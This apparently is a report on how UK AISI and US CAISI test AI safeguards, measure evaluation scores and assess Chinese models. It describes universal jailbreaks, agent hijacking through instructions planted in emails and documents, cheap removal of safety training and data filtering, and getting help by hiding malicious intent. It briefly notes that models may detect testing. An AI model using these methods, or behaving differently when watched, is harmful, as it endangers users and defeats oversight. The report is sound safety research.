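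Seven hours is also short compared with the misuse attempts in the safety case, which last more than two weeks. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can keep using it until the company fixes it, and so spends the seven hours only once. A novice would need far longer than AISI's experts to develop one, but could use one that someone else had published. Bans and quick fixes may therefore protect a model more than the difficulty of finding the first jailbreak does.

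AISI hadn't published a newer comparison of this kind on its blog by late October 2026. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do most of the work of finding jailbreaks, expert hours become a poorer measure of a safeguard's strength. Testers may need to measure how much computing an attack uses, or how many warnings it triggers.

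### Repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described how UK AISI and US CAISI had been attacking the companies' safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that UK AISI tested whether users could get help with biological misuse, while US CAISI looked for ways that outsiders could attack users of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a person's behalf.

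The British work began in May 2025 and covered ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the team unreleased versions of its safeguards, models without some of the usual protections, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let the team read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations, and turned off account bans for the testers. They met about once a week, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round of attacks.

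UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by fixing faults in the product, correcting how it enforced its policies and retraining some of its filters. Some of the faults had let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation.

The American institute, CAISI, found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged into. CAISI's staff at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

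Both institutes tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave the testers several versions of its models, from completely unprotected to fully protected. The testers also got design documents, lists of known weaknesses and the classifiers' live scores for how suspicious each attempt was.

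The government teams found several universal jailbreaks and other weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some of these and improved its detection of others. One jailbreak revealed a deeper problem, so the company redesigned the safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

The companies wrote these accounts, and neither gives a before-and-after measure such as hours of effort. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute received non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but it adds no results. The best evidence of improvement is OpenAI's report that UK AISI thought the full system had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing one.

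The number of faults the testers found isn't a good measure of the danger to the public, because they had help that no criminal would get. That help sped up the testing and let the companies fix weaknesses that outsiders might have taken much longer to find. But a team that has spent months helping to strengthen a safeguard may struggle to judge it as an outsider would.

### Models that anyone can change

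Most of these repairs wouldn't work on an open-weight model. Someone who has downloaded a model can run it without the developer's filters, and no company can ban them or update their copy. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from August 2025, adds that people can undo existing protective training in minutes with dozens of training examples.

AISI's safeguards researchers rated the available measures, which include watermarks, staged releases and not releasing the weights at all. They rated removing harmful material from the training data and giving auditors full access before release among the most important. Full access lets auditors retrain the model as an attacker would and see how dangerous it becomes. The researchers described the ratings as best guesses.

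Filtering the training data is promising because users can't easily extract information that a model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), UK AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford removed text about dangerous biology before training language models. The filtered models stayed weak on the subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it, and their general abilities didn't suffer. AISI reported that filtering resisted this kind of attack more than ten times as well as defences added after training.

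Ten thousand steps is cheap to run. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimated that undoing the protection in the earlier study would cost under $100 if the attacker already had suitable data.

In their own study, UK AISI staff and outside researchers tested filtering on models that learn patterns in proteins. Developers often release such models openly, and some already leave viruses out of the training data to make misuse harder. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without data on viral proteins. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein, and the team compared the predictions with laboratory measurements.

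Filtering worked better on larger models. From the smallest model size to the largest, filtered models improved only about 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins. For other proteins they improved 99% as much, so the safeguard barely hindered ordinary research. Retroviruses accounted for most of the effect on viral proteins.

The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing data, which restored nearly all the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took at most about 20 hours on one high-end chip, or less than $80. The estimate excludes the cost of finding the data, but most viral protein sequences are public. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

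Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single design. They also measured how well the models predict, and nobody yet has a good way to convert that into a risk of harm. Still, recovery costs so little that it is hard to argue that filtering alone would stop a determined group. The researchers suggest also controlling access to the models or the data. Restricting data might work because the models needed examples from a family of viruses to predict its proteins well.

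Even if access to the models is restricted, someone might rebuild one from a published description. On the same day in October 2026, AISI published a test of whether AI coding agents can rebuild biological tools this way.

For general-purpose models, AISI expects safeguards to delay misuse more than prevent it. Strong safeguards on the best closed models give governments and companies time to prepare before others can cheaply build something equally capable. In mid-2026, open-weight models were only months behind the best closed models at hacking, so that time is short.

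### How far the US institute does the same

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats safeguards as a research field of its own, besides testing particular products. In its 2025 agenda, it planned to study the basic limits of whole classes of defence, find cheaper ways to monitor for misuse, and measure what safeguards cost and how much they inconvenience users. It has since worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on how people should report weaknesses in AI safeguards. In October 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that corrupting a model by planting material in its training data may be easier than researchers had believed.

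The American institute does some of this work. It attacks safeguards, has developed new hijacking attacks on agents, has drafted guidance for developers on managing misuse, and has measured how well Chinese models resist jailbreaks. NIST said the work with OpenAI and Anthropic was meant to protect American companies from security risks, including malicious hackers, and to improve the measurement of AI security, whereas UK AISI said it aimed to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers strengthen their systems.

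The British and American institutes differ most clearly in their research on defences. British staff helped build one defence, data filtering, and then published how little an attacker needs to undo it. The American hijacking study left testing defences to later work, and NIST's statement about the two companies mentions no research on new defences. But CAISI gives companies its test results in confidence, so it may do more to improve their defences than its publications suggest.

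## How do the institutes decide how far to trust a score?

Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its attempts at a set of hacking tasks. An institute wants to tell ministers how often the agent would succeed at such tasks in general, but 50% could be the wrong estimate for several reasons. The test may have too few tasks, or most results may come from repeated attempts at the same ones. An AI grader may have marked some attempts wrongly. The tasks may also poorly represent the ability that ministers care about, so even a precise score could be misleading.

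### Five hundred results worth 78

Take a test with 50 tasks and ten attempts at each. If all 500 results were independent, the standard error of a 50% score would be 2.2 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.022). But attempts at the same task tend to turn out the same way. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is zero if one attempt gives no clue to the next, and one if the agent either always passes or always fails any given task. With m attempts per task, N results carry as much information as this many independent ones:

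N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.6, the 500 results give about as much information as 78 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 5.7 points. The 95% interval then runs from 39% to 61%, instead of 46% to 54%.

Extra attempts at the same tasks barely reduce the standard error. With 100 attempts at each task, or 5,000 results, it would still be 5.5 points. Spreading the original 500 attempts over 100 tasks would reduce it to 4.1 points, but somebody would have to write and check another 50 tasks.

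Strong correlation between repeated attempts at the same task is realistic for agents. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) looked at four models' results on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with about ten attempts per task. On most tasks, a model either passed every time or failed every time. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek also found that repeated evaluations often vary more than simple sampling theory predicts, especially for agents.

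### Accuracy on which questions?

Whether 5.7 points is the right standard error depends on what the score is for. According to NIST's *New Report*, which introduced NIST AI 800-3 in February 2026, evaluators often report one accuracy figure without making clear whether it measures benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions that the test represents.

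The difference is large in the 50-task example. Let B be the variance between tasks, W the variance between attempts at the same task, n the number of tasks and m the attempts at each:

- For benchmark accuracy, SE² = W / (n × m).
- For generalized accuracy, SE² = B / n + W / (n × m).

With a correlation of 0.6 between attempts at the same task, the variance between tasks (B) is 0.15 and the variance within tasks (W) is 0.10. The standard error is then 1.4 points if the score is used to estimate performance on those 50 tasks, and 5.7 points if it is used to estimate performance on tasks of that kind in general. The naive figure of 2.2 points overstates the first error and understates the second.

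NIST used results from 22 models on three public benchmarks to compare ways of calculating these figures. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company choosing between two such models would have little reason to expect the higher scorer to do better on new questions.

The agency's main recommendation is that evaluators choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. Every error bar depends on assumptions anyway, such as that attempts are independent, and readers can't challenge an assumption that nobody has stated. NIST demonstrated one option, the generalized linear mixed model. A simple model of this kind has the form

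logit(p) = a − d

where p is the chance of a correct answer, logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p), a is the AI model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. The evaluator estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. This often gave NIST narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it requires more assumptions, and a narrow interval from a badly chosen model is false precision.

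The difficulty estimates can also expose problems with a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST also found that a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. When reading simple tables, the models were fairly consistent across attempts at the same question but did better on some questions than others. Their results on the same question varied more between attempts when they had to judge whether arguments were logically valid. Repeating each question more times would therefore improve the precision of the logic score more than that of the table score, which needs more questions.

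### Borrowing information from related tasks

Some agent tests produce few results because a single task can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. UK AISI built HiBayES, its open-source statistics package, partly for tests with fewer than 20 data points. The package is Bayesian, meaning the analyst starts with a stated range of plausible values, called a prior, and uses the data to narrow it.

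HiBayES uses the fact that evaluation results come in nested groups: attempts belong to tasks, and tasks belong to subjects such as coding. Its simplest example is

correct_j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j), with logit(p_j) ~ Normal(μ, σ)

The model answers each of the n_j questions in subject j correctly with probability p_j, and these probabilities vary around an average shared by all subjects. Each subject's results therefore inform the estimates for the others, which statisticians call partial pooling.

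Suppose an agent passes four out of five cryptography tasks but averages 50% across all kinds of hacking. If its true success rates on different kinds typically vary by about 10 points, five tasks are too few to show that cryptography is an exception. Partial pooling would put its cryptography score at about 55%. If it had passed 80 out of 100, the estimate would be about 74%. (The raw score gets a weight of roughly 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.25/n).)

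This caution prevents overconfident claims, but it can also lead an institute to underestimate a danger. If the agent really is unusually good at cryptography, pooling will understate its ability until there are more results.

Luettgau and colleagues also analysed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The model got about 47% of the coding questions and 84% of the reasoning questions right. Averaging all the answers gives about 78%, which is close to the reasoning score only because there were more reasoning questions. HiBayES put overall performance midway between performance on the two subjects.

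For agents that tend to pass or fail a task every time, the team recommends giving each task its own success rate, θ:

θ ~ Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ)

Here p is the average success rate, and a smaller φ means that repeated attempts at the same task tend to either all succeed or all fail. The correlation between attempts is 1 / (φ + 1), so the correlation of 0.6 in the earlier example corresponds to a φ of two thirds. On GAIA, this version fitted the data better than one with less variation between tasks.

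A range of plausible values also helps when a score falls just below a capability threshold. For example, a developer might promise to act once a model passes 25% of a test. A score of 24%, based on the equivalent of 78 independent results, would still leave about a 42% chance that the model's true pass rate is above the threshold. Someone still has to decide how high that chance can be before the developer must act.

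Luettgau and colleagues suggest treating two models as equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is weak because a model with very few results has an interval so wide that it could contain almost any other model's.

### Checking the grader

A grader's mistakes can bias a score no matter how many runs it includes. Suppose an agent actually succeeds in 20% of runs, and an AI grader passes 15% of the agent's failed runs and rejects 5% of its successful ones. The reported score will be about 31% (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.15). Extra runs will make that score more precise but won't correct the bias.

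UK AISI's method for finding such errors has people and AI graders mark some of the same answers. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, then estimate the graders' habits and the tested models' quality together. For marks from one to ten, their basic formula is

logit(P(mark ≤ j)) = c_j − η, where η = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

The hidden quantity η is how favourably a grader sees an answer, and the cut-points c_j divide it into marks. "Grader" is +1 for the AI and −1 for a person, and "model" is +1 for one tested model and −1 for the other. If β₁ is −0.5, the AI is stricter than a person. It would give a mark of five or less to 73% of the answers if a person would give five or less to half of them.

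Testers can add terms that show whether an AI grader has other biases, such as favouring long answers or answers from its own model family. To separate random disagreement from consistent differences in strictness, testers remove each grader's average strictness from the estimates and measure agreement again. If agreement rises sharply, the graders mostly saw the same differences in quality but used the scale differently, which is much easier to correct than random disagreement.

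Dubois and colleagues used only simulated data, so their results don't show how biased the institute's own graders are. The International Network found real cases of grader bias in its joint tests, including AI judges that were too lenient with agents.

Testers can also do this without Bayesian methods. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a tool that takes a mainly frequentist approach, which doesn't use priors. Its developers, too, warn against running statistics on an AI judge's raw scores.

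### When another run isn't worth it

UK AISI's third tool, optstop, decides when to stop testing. The larger token budgets that newer models need make each attempt more expensive, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes the tool as a way to avoid spending money on estimates that are already good enough. An evaluator chooses the precision in advance, and the software works as follows:

1. It runs some attempts, ideally in random order, and updates the estimated success rate.
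2. It calculates the width of the 97% credible interval, the range that should contain the true rate with 97% probability.
3. If the estimated rate is below 1%, it multiplies that width by five, so that it doesn't stop before a rare success has had a chance to appear.
4. It stops if the width is below the chosen limit, for example five percentage points.
5. It also stops if a line fitted through the most recent widths is nearly flat, because more runs are no longer helping.
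6. Otherwise it continues until the planned budget runs out.

The software applies these rules to each task and to whole groups of tasks, with separate limits for each.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten attempts per question. Pilditch ran every attempt and recorded where the software would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts and changed the scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. An equivalence test pooling all nine settings found that the average change was well within two points either way. This is a stricter test than checking for overlapping intervals, as in HiBayES. The test was inconclusive for three of the settings individually.

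These savings may not carry over to the institute's most expensive tests. Pilditch used public question-and-answer and writing benchmarks rather than long hacking tasks, and expects smaller savings where there are fewer tasks or attempts to begin with. The intervals can also be too narrow. In a simulation of pass-or-fail tests, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

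A score may still be imprecise when its interval levels off and the evaluator stops repeating the tasks. In the 50-task example, the 97% interval for generalized accuracy would stay about 24 points wide however many times the agent repeated the tasks. The tool could save the evaluator from running those repeats, but narrowing the interval would require more tasks.

### Guidance for other evaluators

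The January 2026 draft of NIST AI 800-2 is much less mathematical than AI 800-3. It covers how to choose an objective and an automated benchmark, run the benchmark, and analyse and report the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI, but also for people who read the results, including buyers.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gave NIST the researchers' findings on agent reliability, which an average success rate doesn't show.

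Even a good sample of test questions may differ from what people do with the released product. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4, March 2026), Rao, Keller and colleagues therefore look at monitoring after release. They point out that most pre-release tests take place in controlled environments, and that some models can detect when they are being tested. They drew on 87 papers and on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

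The report divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service runs consistently, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects. It mostly lists unsolved problems, such as how to detect deceptive behaviour and how often to monitor. It doesn't give evaluators a method for checking whether a pre-release score predicted what happened later.

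| Work | Institute | Date | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiBayES | UK | May 2025 | Software for analysing nested results |
| Grader framework | UK | July 2025 | Statistical models for finding graders' biases |
| AI 800-2 (draft) | US | January 2026 | Advice on running automated benchmarks |
| AI 800-3 | US | February 2026 | Definitions of accuracy and a way to estimate it |
| AI 800-4 | US | March 2026 | A survey of problems in monitoring |
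| optstop | UK | August 2026 | Software for deciding when to stop a test |

The British tools deal with problems in UK AISI's own testing, especially expensive runs and small samples. Anyone can download them, and optstop works with Inspect, the institute's testing software. But using HiBayES well takes statistical skill, and its developers rate checking a fitted model as highly demanding. NIST's documents can reach people who will never fit such a model. An official buying a chatbot, for example, could at least ask which kind of accuracy a supplier is quoting.

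HiBayES and AI 800-3 differ in format but use similar mathematics. Both rely on models that separate variation between questions from variation between attempts. NIST demonstrated its approach with 22 models on public benchmarks, which makes it easier to estimate how hard each question is. An institute testing one unreleased model on a few private tasks has less data, so its results depend more on its starting assumptions.

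Both institutes continued this work through their changes of name. AISI published lessons from question-and-answer tests in September 2024, five months before it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and released HiBayES three months after the change. The American institute held its monitoring workshops in April and May 2025 as US AISI, published AI 800-4 as CAISI, and issued its draft guide to measuring uplift as CAISSI.

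## How does the US institute evaluate Chinese models, and what has it found?

Between September 2025 and September 2026, CAISI published at least six assessments of Chinese models, one of them jointly with UK AISI. They cover models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). CAISI has a mandate to study adversaries' AI, and it usually doesn't need the companies' permission because the models are open-weight. In the assessments that estimate a gap, the Chinese models were four to eight months behind the American ones. The findings on cost and security varied more between assessments.

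### DeepSeek, September 2025

The first assessment covered the most subjects. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it built with universities and other federal agencies. It ran the models itself from downloaded weights instead of using DeepSeek's online service, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

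The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model, which Ticong identifies as GPT-5-mini, performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average across 13 benchmarks.

CAISI reported security results for R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their data. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

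CAISI also tested for political content, as the White House had asked. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. To measure adoption, CAISI counted downloads from model-sharing platforms. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, though this doesn't show what share of users had chosen DeepSeek.

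### Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025

CAISI's assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was much shorter. It compared the model with GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss and the earlier DeepSeek models on eight benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. CAISI said the model was the most capable from China when it was released, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

The scores partly support that description. Kimi and V3.1 both scored 40% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, but on CVE-Bench, another hacking benchmark, Kimi scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%. Kimi also outscored GPT-5 on a set of 58 maths problems, by 93.1% to 91.8%, a difference of less than one problem.

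To test for censorship, CAISI asked Kimi political questions in four languages and measured the average share of Communist Party talking points that Kimi's answers agreed with. The score was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and close to zero in Spanish and Arabic. A test in English alone would have missed most of the censorship. CAISI had added questions since September, so these scores can't be compared with those in the DeepSeek report.

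In the first month after its release, Kimi had only 10% as many downloads from the sharing platform Hugging Face as R1 had in its first month, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss, an American model. So gpt-oss had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1. NIST's DeepSeek announcement stressed the rapid spread of Chinese models but didn't mention this.

Downloads are also a weak measure of use, because someone can download a model once, rename it and build it into many products. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that American companies already used Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use was hard to track.

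### DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026

By spring 2026 CAISI could express a model's general ability as a single number. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier.

DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. CAISI found the model closer to GPT-5, partly because of tests DeepSeek hadn't reported. One was PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting command-line programs in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

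V4 Pro did better on cost. CAISI found it cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The comparison used only tasks that both models solved, so it leaves out the cost of failed attempts.

CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommended. It checked its setup for mistakes by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

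### From scores to months

The capability scale uses the same kind of formula as NIST's statistical guidance, based on a model's ability and a task's difficulty. CAISI fitted it to the results of 35 models, then stretched the scale so that 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. With ability A and difficulty D both in points, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − A) / 400))

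A model that solves half the tasks of a given difficulty would solve about 76% of them with 200 more points and 91% with 400 more. The gain in percentage points depends on the model's starting success rate. For example, 400 more points would take a model from 5% to about 34%.

| Model | Estimated ability (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 |
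| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |

GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro, which means its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

To convert points into months, CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date and fits a line through each country's frontier models, meaning those that were better than every earlier model from the same country. The lag is the age of the American models that a Chinese model has caught up with. It doesn't predict when Chinese companies will match today's best American model, which might be an unusually large jump.

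The gap also varies widely between benchmarks, which a single number doesn't show. V4 Pro scored 97% on one maths benchmark, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but only 32% on the hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. The average also depends on the weights. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, even though only one of the nine benchmarks tested abstract reasoning. V4 Pro scored 46% on that benchmark and GPT-5.5 scored 79%, so it may account for a good part of the eight-month gap.

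### GLM-5.2, July 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). The full report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026), describes the model as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was level overall with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and level on hacking with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That puts it about six months behind US models overall and four months behind on hacking.

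The six months can't be compared directly with V4 Pro's eight, because the GLM-5.2 report gives no results for abstract reasoning and adds a new hacking benchmark, ExploitBench. This public test from Carnegie Mellon University contains 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model builds the most powerful attack it can and gets partial credit for milestones such as crashing the program.

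| Benchmark (% score) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

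The maths and science tests have become too easy to separate these models, so most of the visible gap comes from the hacking and software tests. GLM-5.2 scored slightly lower than V4 Pro on PortBench, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

CAISI took some care to test GLM-5.2 fairly. It used a maths prompt that Z.ai recommended, and the model's maths scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. CAISI ran a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai seemed to offer its customers the same version. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

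In this report, CAISI resumed the security tests it had left out since September 2025, with better results for the Chinese model. CAISI planted 31 publicly known hijacking attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, and none worked on GLM-5.2. It also used software that keeps writing new attacks for a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task, so the ranking is tentative.

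GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks with no stated malicious purpose, so an attacker could get help by not revealing their intent. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded how detailed those answers were, but not whether they were correct.

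### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published the results on 23 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking because the way the model was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. The top American models, which the institutes didn't name, averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). None of Kimi K3's 41 attempts reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The American models reached it an average of 20 times.

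Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting either kind of attack.

The institutes placed Kimi K3 on CAISI's capability scale using ExploitBench alone, which left its position much less certain than those of the other models. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score rose to 24%, from 21.4% in the report published six days earlier, and neither document explains the small difference.

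In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published an assessment of the model's hacking ability on 17 September and ranked it above every earlier open-weight model. This is CAISI's last known assessment in the series before a halt, which a later section discusses.

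*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), a study done at Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, as Claude Mythos Preview could, and that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, so its comparison needs independent confirmation, but CAISI's ranking at least supports the view that GLM-5.3 was an advance.

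The House Homeland Security Committee used both findings to argue that it was no longer safe to assume Chinese models were six months behind in cybersecurity. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the two models are as close as Anthropic's tests suggest, the committee was right about hacking, though this is weak evidence about other abilities.

### The British estimate

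UK AISI measured the same gap with its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones on hacking. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four difficulty levels. CAISI, using mostly different tasks, had also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking. V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

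On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best hacking models when it was new. V4 Pro's lag on long attacks was therefore more than seven months, so the headline range for the lag fits GLM-5.2 better. UK AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. A model with the necessary hacking skills can also stall there because it is poor at planning.

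The true gap may be slightly smaller, because UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 in the same way once Moonshot released the weights, but AISI's blog listed no such follow-up by late November 2026.

### What CAISI added and dropped

| | DeepSeek, Sept 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, Dec 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
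|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American models compared | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Mainly Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Not named |
| Capability | Behind on almost every test | Behind on hacking and software | 8 months behind (scale added) | Level with GPT-5.2; Opus 4.6 on hacking | Hacking only: well behind |
| Cost | US model 35% cheaper | Dropped | Restored: 53% cheaper to 41% dearer | Dropped | – |
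| Agent hijacking | 12 times the US rate | Dropped | – | Restored: no public attack worked | Dropped |
| Jailbreaks and refusals | 94% answered (US: 8%) | Dropped | – | Restored: refused most malicious requests | Didn't refuse hacking tasks |
| Political censorship | 4 times as many false narratives | 26% in Chinese, 7% in English | Dropped | – | – |
| Adoption | Downloads up nearly 1,000% | Under 5% of gpt-oss's | Dropped | – | – |

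CAISI's published assessments stopped covering political censorship and adoption after the second one, and hacking became the main subject. The GLM-5.3 assessment continued that trend. CAISI may have kept measuring the other subjects without publishing the results.

### Which American model to compare?

A Chinese model can look cheap or expensive depending on which model it is compared with. NIST announced in 2025 that DeepSeek lagged on cost, based on a comparison with one small American model. In 2026, CAISI compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with another small model and got mixed results. UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both models always solved. V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task, 98% less than Opus 4.5 at $12.50.

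CAISI partly addressed this problem in the V4 Pro evaluation by explaining how it chose the American model for comparison. It ruled out models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This clear rule makes the comparison useful to someone looking for the cheapest adequate model. But because the rule excludes expensive models, the comparison can't show how much a company would save by switching from one of them.

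Security comparisons have a similar problem. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters on and the Chinese models without added filters. CAISI explained that this matched what the public gets from the American companies and what someone gets by running a Chinese model on their own servers. The comparison is fair for a buyer choosing between the two, but it doesn't show whether Z.ai did a worse job than American companies of training its model to refuse, since the filters may account for much of the difference.

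An American open-weight model would be a better comparison for that question. CAISI included one, gpt-oss, in 2025, but the American models it names for the GLM-5.2 security tests are all closed. This may be partly due to a lack of candidates. The House Homeland Security Committee found that the US had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance companies wanted.

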